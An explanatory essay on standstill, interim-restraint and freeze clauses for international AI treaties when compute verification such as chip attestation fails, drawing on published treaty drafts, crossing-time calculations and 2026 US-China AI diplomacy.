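# Standstill and interim restraint clauses for AI treaties when verification fails

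## What a standstill clause does in an AI agreement

A standstill clause obliges the parties to an agreement to stop certain activities, or not to expand them, for a limited time. The everyday word for this duty is "freeze". In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), the clause would apply when part of the system for checking compliance stops working. The parties would, for instance, halt large training runs or stop installing new chips while engineers repaired the fault. No AI treaty with such a clause is in force and little writing deals with the subject directly, so most of the evidence comes from treaty drafts, arms control and industries that have rules for what to do when a monitor fails.

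### Limits on training, and how to check them

Developers build a large AI model by training it, which means adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) over and over against a huge body of data. The size of a training run is the count of arithmetic operations in it, and one operation is one FLOP. For the most common type of model, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

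A token is a word or a piece of a word in the training data. Training a model with 2 trillion parameters on 80 trillion tokens takes a little under 10^27 FLOP. Later rounds of training, in which software scores the model's attempts at set tasks, add to the total.

An agreement could forbid training runs above some number of floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can calculate this number before a run starts, and it roughly indicates how capable the model will be. But better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models over time.

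Chips come in because the total has a second formula:

total FLOP = chips × operations per second × share of that speed in use × seconds

Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, though real runs often achieve less than half of that. Negotiators can count other chips in H100-equivalents. They need this count because a state could otherwise carry out a forbidden run on undeclared chips. A cap on chips alone would be simpler to check, because chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, but it would not cover how the chips were used.

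Among the methods for checking compliance, hardware attestation comes closest to checking the FLOP limit itself. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a record of what it is or what it has run. An inspector in another country can check the signature to confirm that the record came from that chip and was not altered on the way. The inspector never sees the model or the data, which matters to states with secrets to keep. Existing chips can attest to their identity and software, but a trustworthy log of the operations in every job would take further engineering.

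Metering works from outside the chip. Power meters show how hard a data centre is working. Network meters show how much traffic passes between chips, which helps distinguish training from answering users' requests, because the chips in a big training run exchange results constantly, while chips that answer requests mostly work in smaller groups. Cameras show whether anyone has moved or opened the equipment. During on-site inspections, inspectors walk through the building, count chips and compare serial numbers. These inspections are slow and intermittent, and even if every chip is in place, inspectors still don't know what the chips computed last month.

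Any of these layers can fail without anyone having cheated. A storm can take out meters, a supplier can lose control of its signing keys, and a pandemic can ground inspectors. Attestation can fail in a worse way, because one flaw in a common chip design affects every site at once. In 2018, researchers used the Foreshadow flaw to extract attestation keys from SGX, a protected area in Intel's processors. An attacker with such a key could sign false reports that looked genuine. Verification is degraded when at least one layer has become unreliable but others still work, and the parties then have to manage with the remaining layers.

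### An invented case

In a hypothetical agreement with illustrative figures, States A and B forbid training runs above 10^27 FLOP. State A, which leads in AI, has 2,000,000 H100-equivalents in declared data centres, and State B has 1,000,000. They check compliance in three layers: hardware attestation, power and network metering with cameras, and on-site inspection.

On day 0 someone finds a flaw that makes attestation reports forgeable in both states. Neither state caused the flaw, and there is no sign that either has used it. But a report that a job stopped at 8 × 10^26 FLOP is no longer reliable evidence, and neither are old reports if the flaw existed when the chips signed them.

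The meters still show that A's data centres are busy, and inspectors can still find the chips, but A can no longer prove to B that the chips are working on several permitted runs rather than one forbidden run. Nor can it prove that no run has continued an earlier one from a saved copy of the model, taking their combined total past 10^27. Network traffic gives hints about both, but is a poor substitute for a signed total. B cannot prove these things to A either.

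### Three rules for a failed layer

The agreement could provide that the parties carry on under the existing limits, that they freeze, or that each is released from its obligations.

If A and B carry on, runs below 10^27 FLOP continue and the ban on larger ones stays in force. This disrupts almost nothing, and it has a precedent. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, kept its limits when the pandemic stopped inspections in March 2020, while satellites and data exchanges kept working. Carrying on is reasonable if the remaining layers of verification would still catch a serious violation, or if the repair will be quick. Otherwise, A and B have to trust each other to keep to the limit until verification is repaired.

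Under a freeze, A and B would stop their large training runs, including those the agreement normally permits, and perhaps stop installing new chips as well. The technical case for a freeze is that it simplifies the task of the remaining verification layers. It is difficult to distinguish a run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP from one of 2 × 10^27 with a power meter and a network meter, but easier to detect whether any large run is happening, because an idle cluster draws little power and carries little traffic. The advantage shrinks if the same chips keep serving users during the freeze, since the data centre then stays busy for legitimate reasons.

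Release frees each party from its limits, either until verification is repaired or permanently. Its defenders can argue that no state should have to honour a limit it cannot check on the other side. But under release, a software bug has the same effect as a withdrawal. A, which has twice as many chips as B, could start the largest run it could manage on day 1, and B would have to assume that it had. A party that already wanted to leave the agreement would also have a reason to look for flaws in the verification system, or to plant one.

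Whether a freeze is better than carrying on depends on a comparison that each party makes for itself. In a simplified form, made up here for illustration, let *p* be the chance that the other side completes a forbidden run during the repair if there is no freeze, and *q* the chance if there is one. Let *L* be the loss from such a run, *c* the cost of the freeze per day and *T* the length of the repair in days. The freeze is worth it for that party if

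(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c* × *T*

Much of the disagreement over freezes is about the terms on the left. If the repair takes less than the crossing time, the shortest time in which a party could complete a forbidden run with the chips it diverts, then *p* is close to zero and the freeze prevents almost no harm. If the remaining layers are so weak that a party could keep training undetected during the freeze, *q* is nearly as large as *p*, and the freeze restrains only the party that obeys it. A freeze therefore makes most sense when the repair is long enough to be dangerous and the other layers are good enough to detect violations. People who think a model above the limit could do catastrophic harm will set *L* so high that even a small difference between *p* and *q* justifies a freeze, while people who regard the limit as cautious will set it lower.

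The two states also stand to lose different things. A freeze idles more of A's hardware than B's, but it preserves A's lead, and B may suspect that A is in no hurry to see the repair finished. A freeze also gives anyone who finds a flaw a reason to keep quiet if reporting it would halt work at their own laboratories, and a state that keeps quiet can exploit the flaw. There is less reason to hide a flaw if work continues during the repair, because reporting it then does the finder little harm. These objections bear on how long a freeze lasts and who pays for it as much as on whether to have one.

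### Standstill and related terms

Diplomats and journalists use several words for stopping things, and the legal effects differ.

A standstill is a temporary duty under the agreement to keep activity as it was recorded on a baseline date. If party A had 2,000,000 H100-equivalents on that date, a freeze on new chips would hold it at that number. The rest of the agreement stays in force, so a standstill adds to the parties' existing obligations.

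Interim restraint is looser than a standstill. The parties undertake to stay within agreed limits while the full agreement, or its verification, is not working, and the undertaking is often political rather than legally binding. A and B could go on training as long as they stayed below 10^27 FLOP. In practice this can look the same as continuing to comply with the agreement, but interim restraint can also continue after the legal duty ends.

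A moratorium is a pause in an activity. It doesn't require a treaty or a failure in monitoring, and a single state or company can declare one alone. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began a moratorium on nuclear tests in 1958, which ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. An open letter in March 2023 proposed a six-month moratorium on training the most powerful AI systems.

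Suspending a treaty has the opposite effect from a standstill. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, suspension temporarily releases the parties from performing the treaty towards each other, though they must avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption. In the invented case, suspension would free A and B to train above the limit, whereas a standstill would stop them from training even up to it. A state can also combine suspension with interim restraint, as Russia did in February 2023 when it announced that it was suspending New START but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

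### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but they have not agreed to limit training, so a standstill clause would have nothing to protect yet. Their first AI dialogue took place in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which reported a briefing by China's commerce ministry. Later that month, at a summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely.

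The channel is the part of this closest to a standstill clause, because a state that discovered forged attestation reports would need a similar line to give notice. However, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. The next exchange, due in November, was expected to take up those gaps. 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed common risk grades, rules for reporting incidents and the participation of more countries, but not limits on training. The reporting rules would have to settle deadlines, what information to share and how to respond to a party that failed to report.

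US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue in similar terms in early November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he presented it as a way for the two countries to share testing methods and alert each other to serious incidents. Another account of the same speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), adds that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

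Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The account mentions no cap on computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Trump also told the other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, though he said that its bad elements needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

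It is unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, still described the next round as due that month. Trump and Xi are to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

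## What published treaty drafts say about AI chips that cannot be verified

Governments are still discussing incident reports rather than limits on training, so the treaty texts that address unverifiable chips come from researchers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted one of the most detailed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. Their text has fifteen articles with commentary. They offer it as an illustration and describe its numbers as guesses.

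The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Both thresholds are far below the 10^27 FLOP in the invented case. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be housed in a declared facility and monitored continuously. Existing models may keep answering users' requests as long as inspectors can distinguish this work from training. Articles VI and VII cover what happens if monitoring falls short.

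### Powering off chips and halting production

Under Article VII(3), the Coalition Technical Body, a staff of experts, assesses whether current methods give "sufficient assurance" that AI hardware is not being used for prohibited purposes. If the methods do not, the operator must power the hardware off, and inspectors or another approved method must keep confirming that it stays off.

This is stricter than a standstill on large training runs, because it also ends permitted work such as serving users. But it applies only to hardware the Technical Body cannot verify. If a flaw affected only State A's chips, State B could carry on as before.

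The rule is not triggered just because one verification method fails. Article VII(1) lets the Technical Body combine several methods: inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips, operators' declarations of their workloads, reruns of those workloads to check the declarations, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. In the invented case, the Technical Body would have to judge whether the meters, cameras and inspectors were enough without attestation. The draft sets no standard for that judgement, such as the size of run that the remaining methods must be able to detect.

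The rule also covers chips that never had adequate verification. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that remote monitoring with current technology probably has security holes, so chips would need either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown until the technology matures. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms that could withstand a capable state. A shutdown under Article VII(3) could therefore last much longer than it takes to fix a software bug.

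The draft is so strict partly because its training limit is low. Scher and colleagues calculated how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming the chips run in an 8-bit number format at half their top speed.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | 2 years |

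A large data centre can cross the FLOP limit in less time than almost any repair takes. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, the same 100,000 chips would need about 116 days to reach it, which would leave far more time to fix a fault before anyone had to switch anything off.

However, a training run that crosses the 10^24 FLOP limit after three hours does not produce a dangerous model by then. The limit is deliberately set slightly below the training compute of models that were near the state of the art in August 2025, as a buffer against better training methods. A longer verification failure is a stronger reason to power off the chips, because 100,000 unmonitored chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days, or 260 times the limit.

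Article VI(2) applies a similar rule to factories. Production halts where tracking of new AI chips is "not feasible or implemented", which covers both factories that cannot be monitored and those not yet equipped for monitoring. Production may resume when the Technical Body declares that acceptable measures are in place, whereas Article VII(3) does not state how its halt ends.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and Scher and colleagues believe that only two or three plants support the manufacturing process used for most AI chips. If a tracking failure halted production at one of those plants, every party could lose supply, including those whose own monitoring worked.

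### Milder limits and remote deactivation

Article VII(4) allows the Technical Body to limit the bandwidth between chips, their calculation speed or their numerical precision as an alternative to a shutdown.

A bandwidth limit slows large training runs much more than it slows answering users' requests, because large training runs need so much traffic between chips. But such limits are becoming less effective. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites Google DeepMind research in which distributed large-scale training used about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required, with comparable model performance.

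A speed limit lengthens the time chips need to reach a given amount of computation. At a tenth of their normal rate, the 100,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, though they would also serve users more slowly. Precision limits help separate AI from other computing, because AI work mostly uses short number formats while many scientific simulations need long ones.

The draft doesn't require the Technical Body to try these limits before ordering a shutdown. In practice the limits could still come first, because the condition in Article VII(3) is no longer met if a speed or bandwidth limit restores sufficient assurance.

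Article VII(1)(d) lists remote deactivation among the methods that verification may include. It would let the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, disable chips if the Council cannot verify compliance. Because the Council acts by consensus, a state with a seat would have to agree before the Council could disable that state's chips. In the invented case, if the flaw lies in the chips' security features, the off switch may also be unreliable.

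The notes on withdrawal describe a stronger version, in which the United States and China could install mutual kill switches that let either country permanently shut off the other's clusters. The treaty text omits this option in favour of "minimal deterrence methods".

### Who decides, and what either power can veto

Article III puts the United States and China on the Executive Council, which can admit other members. The Council appoints and can recall the Director-General, who heads the Technical Body. It adopts proposals only by consensus, and each member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council can respond faster, and that powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their interests.

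In a dispute over unverifiable chips, these rules favour whichever state prefers things as they are. Suppose states A and B hold the two seats and the Technical Body finds that A's chips are unverifiable. A can veto the finding and keep the chips running. If A lets the shutdown go ahead, the chips presumably restart when the Technical Body finds verification adequate again, and B can veto that finding.

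B might argue that A has no such veto, because Article III allows vetoes of the Technical Body's "decisions", while Article VII(3) refers to what the body "assesses". MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement doesn't settle the point, since it states both that a facility must shut down if its chips cannot be verified and that Council members can veto the Technical Body's decisions. The draft sets no deadline for a veto and does not specify whether the chips stay on while the Council considers the matter, although its article on disputes between parties requires first replies within hours and days.

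The Director-General can also immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. Such an emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The power does not extend to verification methods under Article VII. After a failure of attestation, the Director-General could effectively freeze training by lowering the training limit to almost nothing, but a single Council member could end the freeze on day 30 by withholding approval.

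### What the draft leaves open

The draft sets no time limit for a shutdown under Article VII(3). A chip does not become verifiable just because 90 days have passed, which is a good reason not to restart chips automatically. It is a weaker reason to have no deadlines at all, since a deadline could also require a new assessment, a change of method or a vote.

No one has a duty to repair the fault either. The nearest provision is Article VII(6), under which the Technical Body leads research into better monitoring and the parties support it, with details left to an annex. This covers the development of verification technology in general, but does not require a chip manufacturer to share the design of a faulty component or a state to report progress on the repair.

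The members of the Executive Council pay for the coalition's regular budget, but the draft has no rule for sharing the losses of those whose chips stand idle. The paper discusses compensation in other settings. Governments might pay owners to move small clusters into monitored facilities, and the United States might have to compensate owners under its constitution if it seized their chips to centralise them. Neither idea covers a data centre that has obeyed every rule but must still switch off because of a supplier's mistake.

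The draft also has no special procedure for a long deadlock. If the Council cannot agree on a proposal, it does not adopt it. The parties hold a review conference only every three years, a long wait for a company with idle chips. A state can withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it must give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable, so withdrawing would not get its data centres running again.

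The remaining route, Article XII, is dangerous. It allows parties to take "Protective Actions" against a state if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement, including Article VII. These actions can include sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. Refusing to power off chips is not in itself evidence of such work. But the dispute would arise because outsiders could not tell what the chips were doing, so each side would be judging the other's intentions with poor information.

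### Why the agreement has no end date

Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues note that this is common in treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they chose it mainly because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short. They also expect governments to need years to deal with other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. An open-ended agreement permits a long halt, and leaders can shorten it if they later judge that to be safe. One possible condition for lifting the restrictions is that alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has a record of success over several years.

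This reasoning applies to the whole agreement. It does not show that a shutdown caused by a faulty meter or a forged signature should also be open-ended, since engineers can often estimate how long the repair will take.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year term for the whole agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The aim is to let the parties respond before an outsider catches up. The main weakness of a fixed term, which Finke acknowledges, is that developers who expect it to lapse can spend the final months preparing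 to race.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, a leader and a follower, that pause AI development. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other country less time to respond. Cooperation holds while the monitoring needed to deter such a project costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In one worked example, cooperation holds until month 18.9. Verified safety research by both countries extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

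These months depend on the example's assumptions, but if a verification layer fails and the remaining methods cost more or catch less, cooperation in Gan's model would break down earlier. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the Council cap the annual production of AI chips and restricts research into more efficient ones. Both measures would delay this breakdown.

### An earlier draft, and two designs that combine several safeguards

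*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the treaty, appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It contains nearly the same rules on halting production, powering off hardware and limiting chips, but without remote deactivation. The larger difference is that an international agency would run the treaty under a 15-member council, which would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and make most decisions by majority vote. Neither the United States nor China could block a shutdown alone, which lowers the risk of deadlock but makes it harder to imagine either of them signing.

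The two drafts also differ on what happens when officials do not respond. In the earlier draft, a developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could go ahead if the agency had not responded within 30 days, unless the agency gave notice that it needed longer. In the later draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. If the agency were overloaded or divided, training would therefore proceed under the earlier draft but be held up under the later one.

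Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system for halting training above a set limit. It combines controls built into hardware, tracking of chips and their users, and legal restrictions. They compare these to the legs of a tripod, because the system is liable to collapse if any one is missing.

Under offline licensing, one of the proposed hardware controls, each chip receives a fixed budget of operations and stops, or slows severely, once the budget is used up. The operator must then obtain a new licence from a national regulator or treaty body. If the issuers stopped cooperating or went offline, chips would gradually stop as their budgets ran out. Under Article VII(3), by contrast, chips keep running until the Technical Body finds a problem. Offline licensing depends on secure keys, however, and a simple version installed through a software update could be open to forgery.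 If signing keys leaked, chips could keep running on false licences while the regulator believed it had stopped them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that intercept network traffic, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself. If chip attestation failed, the other five layers would still be in place, and the parties might not need a freeze.

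Most of that protection does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect the chip-based and device-based layers to remain open to evasion until substantial research is done, while the layers that depend on people could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation. A treaty signed soon would therefore rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies when its technical methods failed.

Baker and colleagues designed their backup layers of verification for large violations, which they define as the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand H100s training for two months at 40 per cent of their top speed would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations (FLOP), four times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. A run just over that limit could be too small for some of the backup layers to catch. Baker and colleagues warn that small uses of computing power can fall within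 the error margins of power sensors and involve few people who could report them. A violation of a 10^27 FLOP limit would be much larger, and the parties would have better grounds for relying on the layers that still worked.

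## How a freeze starts: who decides, how quickly and with what authority

If the layers that still work are too weak to rely on, someone has to decide that a freeze begins. A false alarm halts lawful work, and after a few, operators learn to ignore the alarm. A missed failure lets one state train above the limit while the other still trusts its reports. An agreement could leave the decision to an automatic threshold, a technical body or any single party. The examples below again use the invented States A and B, and figures without a named source are illustrations.

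### An automatic threshold

An automatic trigger starts the freeze when a measurement named in the agreement passes a set value. For instance, states A and B could agree to freeze if more than 5 per cent of declared chips send no valid attestation report for 24 hours. Neither state has to accuse the other to start the freeze, and neither can veto it.

The more often the test runs, the more often such a rule raises a false alarm. If a daily test gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand, the chance of at least one false freeze in a year is 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31 per cent. Requiring two bad days in a row cuts that chance to about 0.04 per cent if the errors are independent, but the freeze starts a day later. Real faults are rarely independent, though. If a storm disables a site's meters on Monday, they will often still be down on Tuesday.

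Missed failures are the bigger problem. This kind of threshold detects missing reports but not forged ones. In the hypothetical case, every chip keeps sending reports that look valid, so the count of missing reports does not rise. The parties could add a rule that a working forgery starts the freeze, but someone would then have to judge whether the forgery works, and the trigger would no longer be automatic. A state that wanted to interrupt its rival's training could also trigger the freeze by sabotaging some meters.

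### A finding by a technical body

Article VII(3) of the draft by Scher and colleagues, which powers off chips when the Technical Body finds verification inadequate, is a trigger of this type. Article IV contains two narrower triggers. The Technical Body can order a pause in a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. A state that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the Technical Body's approval. Both triggers depend on evidence about a particular run or model, which the parties lack when attestation fails.

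Experts can tell a broken meter from a forged signature, so they should raise fewer false alarms than a fixed numerical threshold would. They can also recognise failures that the treaty's drafters did not foresee. But they need time, and often the cooperation of a chip manufacturer that is reluctant to publish its mistakes. They also have a reason to hesitate, because people will notice an unnecessary shutdown immediately but may never discover a missed failure.

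The draft makes the two leading powers, the United States and China, less dependent on the Technical Body's judgement. Under Article X, the Technical Body must pass them everything it receives without filtering, and each country runs its own verification effort. Either country could therefore conclude before the Technical Body does that attestation has failed. But under Article VII, neither could impose a shutdown on its own.

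### A declaration by one party

An agreement could instead let any party declare that verification has failed, and the freeze would bind everyone from that moment. This option is the fastest and the least likely to miss a real failure, since one party's suspicion is enough. It also lets a party act on secret evidence. If B's intelligence service learns that someone in A has stolen a signing key, B can trigger the freeze without revealing how it knows.

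States could also abuse a freeze that is this easy to start. B, which is behind, could declare a failure just as A was about to finish an important run. Requiring the declaring state to freeze too gives A little protection, because B has fewer chips to idle.

Limits on use would help more, and Scher and colleagues include some in other parts of their draft. They cap challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites, at 20 a year in any one state's territory. A state that takes Protective Actions must publish a statement of its purpose, the activities it is targeting and when it will stop, and the Executive Council reviews the action. A standstill clause could borrow the annual cap, the written reasons and the later review. It should probably omit the rule that the Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, since that lets a Council member block an inspection in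 its own territory.

The parties can adopt more than one trigger. An automatic threshold is good at catching lost data, and a declaration by one party is better for a suspected forgery. Either could start a brief freeze while the technical body, which is slower and more accurate, investigates.

### A provisional hold

A provisional hold is a brief stop that starts at once, on limited evidence, and lapses on a fixed date unless the parties or their technical body confirm it.

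The case for it is that a short stop needs less proof than a long one. Let *π* be the probability that the failure is real, *B* the loss that a stop would prevent if it is, and *K* the cost of the stop. Stopping is worthwhile if

*π* × *B* > *K*

Suppose the loss *B* is 20 units and a five-day hold does 1 unit of harm. The hold is worthwhile if the probability of a real failure is above 5 per cent. At the same daily rate, a 60-day freeze does 12 units of harm, so for the same loss the probability must be above 60 per cent. A suspicious log file might justify the hold, but the full freeze would need evidence closer to a demonstration that the forgery works.

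The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill, has a similar mechanism, although it deals with dangerous models rather than broken verification. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model after a preliminary determination, before making the full written finding that a longer order requires. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at the latest. If the developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to rule, five days would remain to issue a final order.

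The bill also prevents the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. A treaty would need an equivalent rule. Without one, a state could freeze an activity indefinitely without proving anything, by declaring a new hold each time the old one lapsed.

Forty-five days is a long time to stop on one rival's word, so A and B might prefer about 14 days. Who confirms the hold matters as much as its length. If confirmation needs both states' consent, a state with something to hide can refuse until the hold expires. If the hold continues until both agree to lift it, the state that declared it can prolong it indefinitely. Having the technical body confirm the hold by a vote that neither state can veto avoids both outcomes, provided each state trusts the body's members. A confirmed freeze would also need its own time limits.

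### How long a forbidden run takes

A hold is useful only if it begins before a forbidden run could finish. The time available, the crossing time, follows from the formula for total operations. Suppose a party has *N* chips and diverts a share *f* of them, and each chip performs *r* operations a second. The diverted chips together perform *f* × *N* × *r* operations a second, so a forbidden run of *C* operations takes

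*T* = *C* / (*f* × *N* × *r*)

Scher and colleagues put *r* at about 10^15 for an H100. That is the chip's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or about half its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a rate they call realistic but optimistic. Their draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer could not get under the limit by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

If State A diverts all 2,000,000 of its chips to a run of 10^27 FLOP, the run takes 10^27 / (2 × 10^6 × 10^15) = 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days. With a tenth of its chips, the run takes 58 days.

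The formula is for a run that starts from zero, but A may already have a lawful run at 8 × 10^26 FLOP on the day attestation fails. If *D* is the number of operations already done, the time left is (*C* − *D*) / (*f* × *N* × *r*), which here is a fifth of the full crossing time.

| Party and share of chips diverted | Run starts from zero | Run has reached 8 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| State A, all chips | 5.8 days | 1.2 days |
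| State A, one tenth | 58 days | 11.6 days |
| State B, all chips | 11.6 days | 2.3 days |
| State B, one tenth | 116 days | 23 days |

Full diversion is an extreme case. A would have to cut off every user of its AI services, which the whole world would notice, and make all its chips work together as one cluster. Real runs are also less efficient than the 5.8-day figure assumes. At 40 per cent of top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the run would take A 14.5 days. Diverting a tenth of A's chips is more plausible, though that is still 200,000 chips.

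The formula also gives the share of chips a party would need to finish a run within a given period. If the parties took 30 days to decide and work continued meanwhile, A could complete a run from zero with 19 per cent of its chips, and B with 39 per cent. A 30-day decision might therefore be tolerable if the remaining layers of verification could reliably detect a diversion of that size. Runs already close to the limit need faster action, and a hold could stop those first.

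The crossing time also has to be long enough for someone to notice the fault, the parties to decide, and the operators to stop. If the flaw existed for 60 days before anyone found it, A could already have finished a run on a tenth of its chips, and even the fastest trigger would be too late to stop it.

### Comparing the draft's deadlines

Under Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party whose compliance is questioned by another party must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 10 days for such a reply. Scher and colleagues halved that limit because digital developments spread quickly, and they say even 5 days may be too long.

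Allowing 5 days for an explanation is quick enough if the run starts from zero on a tenth of A's chips, because it leaves 53 days to investigate and respond. If the run uses all of A's chips, it leaves about 19 hours, assuming the 5 days start with the original notice. If they start when A acknowledges the notice, the explanation could arrive after 6.5 days, when the run would already be over. If the run had already reached 8 × 10^26 FLOP, A could cross the limit in 28 hours, before the acknowledgement was even due.

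Article XI doesn't require anyone to stop work while the parties exchange questions and answers. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the concerned party can take the matter to the Executive Council, which has no deadline for deciding. With a provisional hold, the exchange could take 5 or 10 days without giving a cheating party time to finish its work.

All of A's chips together would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 500 seconds, so even a 30-minute deadline like the one in OpenAI's alert rule would be too slow. The draft instead relies on inspectors to approve a run before it begins.

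### What binds the states

The strongest legal basis for a freeze is a clause that both states accepted when they joined the agreement. When the trigger occurs, each owes the other a duty to freeze, without having to negotiate it during a crisis.

General treaty law is a poor substitute for a standstill clause. Article 72(2) of the Vienna Convention bars parties from obstructing a suspended treaty's resumption, which resembles a standstill, but it applies only during a suspension, and a verification failure does not suspend a treaty by itself. A state that wants to suspend a treaty because another party breached it must normally give notice and allow at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. That is longer than the 58 days A would need with a tenth of its chips.

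It is also unclear what Article 72(2) would forbid. Suppose A and B suspended their agreement and A then trained a model above 10^27 FLOP. B could argue that the run obstructed resumption, because A now had a capability the treaty was meant to prevent. A could answer that the treaty limits future runs and that those limits could resume at any time. B would have a better case if A removed the meters or spread its chips among secret sites, since that would make it physically harder to verify compliance again. Article 72(2) therefore seems to protect the means of verification better than the limit on training.

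The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law. A drafter who wanted certainty would write the duty into the AI agreement, naming the activities it covers and setting a baseline date.

### What binds the companies

A treaty binds states, but private companies own many of the chips. Under the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach, so it would be responsible if a company in its territory ignored the freeze. That responsibility gives the state a reason to make sure it has the power to stop the company, but does not itself grant that power.

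The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaty obligations do not become enforceable domestic law until Congress legislates, and that the President alone cannot make them enforceable. A finding by an international technical body might therefore bind the United States and still have no legal force against a laboratory in California. Congress has passed the necessary legislation for earlier treaties. Scher and colleagues point to the 1998 act that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention and to changes in the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

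The US executive branch already has some power over AI companies. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to obtain approval before foreign nationals could use two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by blocking both models for all users, according to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export-control law. Another Cato Institute commentary (2026) criticised the lack of a transparent and thorough process.

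The episode shows that a government can take a model out of service quickly without a new law. It is weaker evidence that a government could stop a training run the same way. Export controls govern transfers to foreigners, so they may not cover a run that an American company carries out at home for its own purposes. They might cover part of the run if foreign employees work on it, because US rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export.

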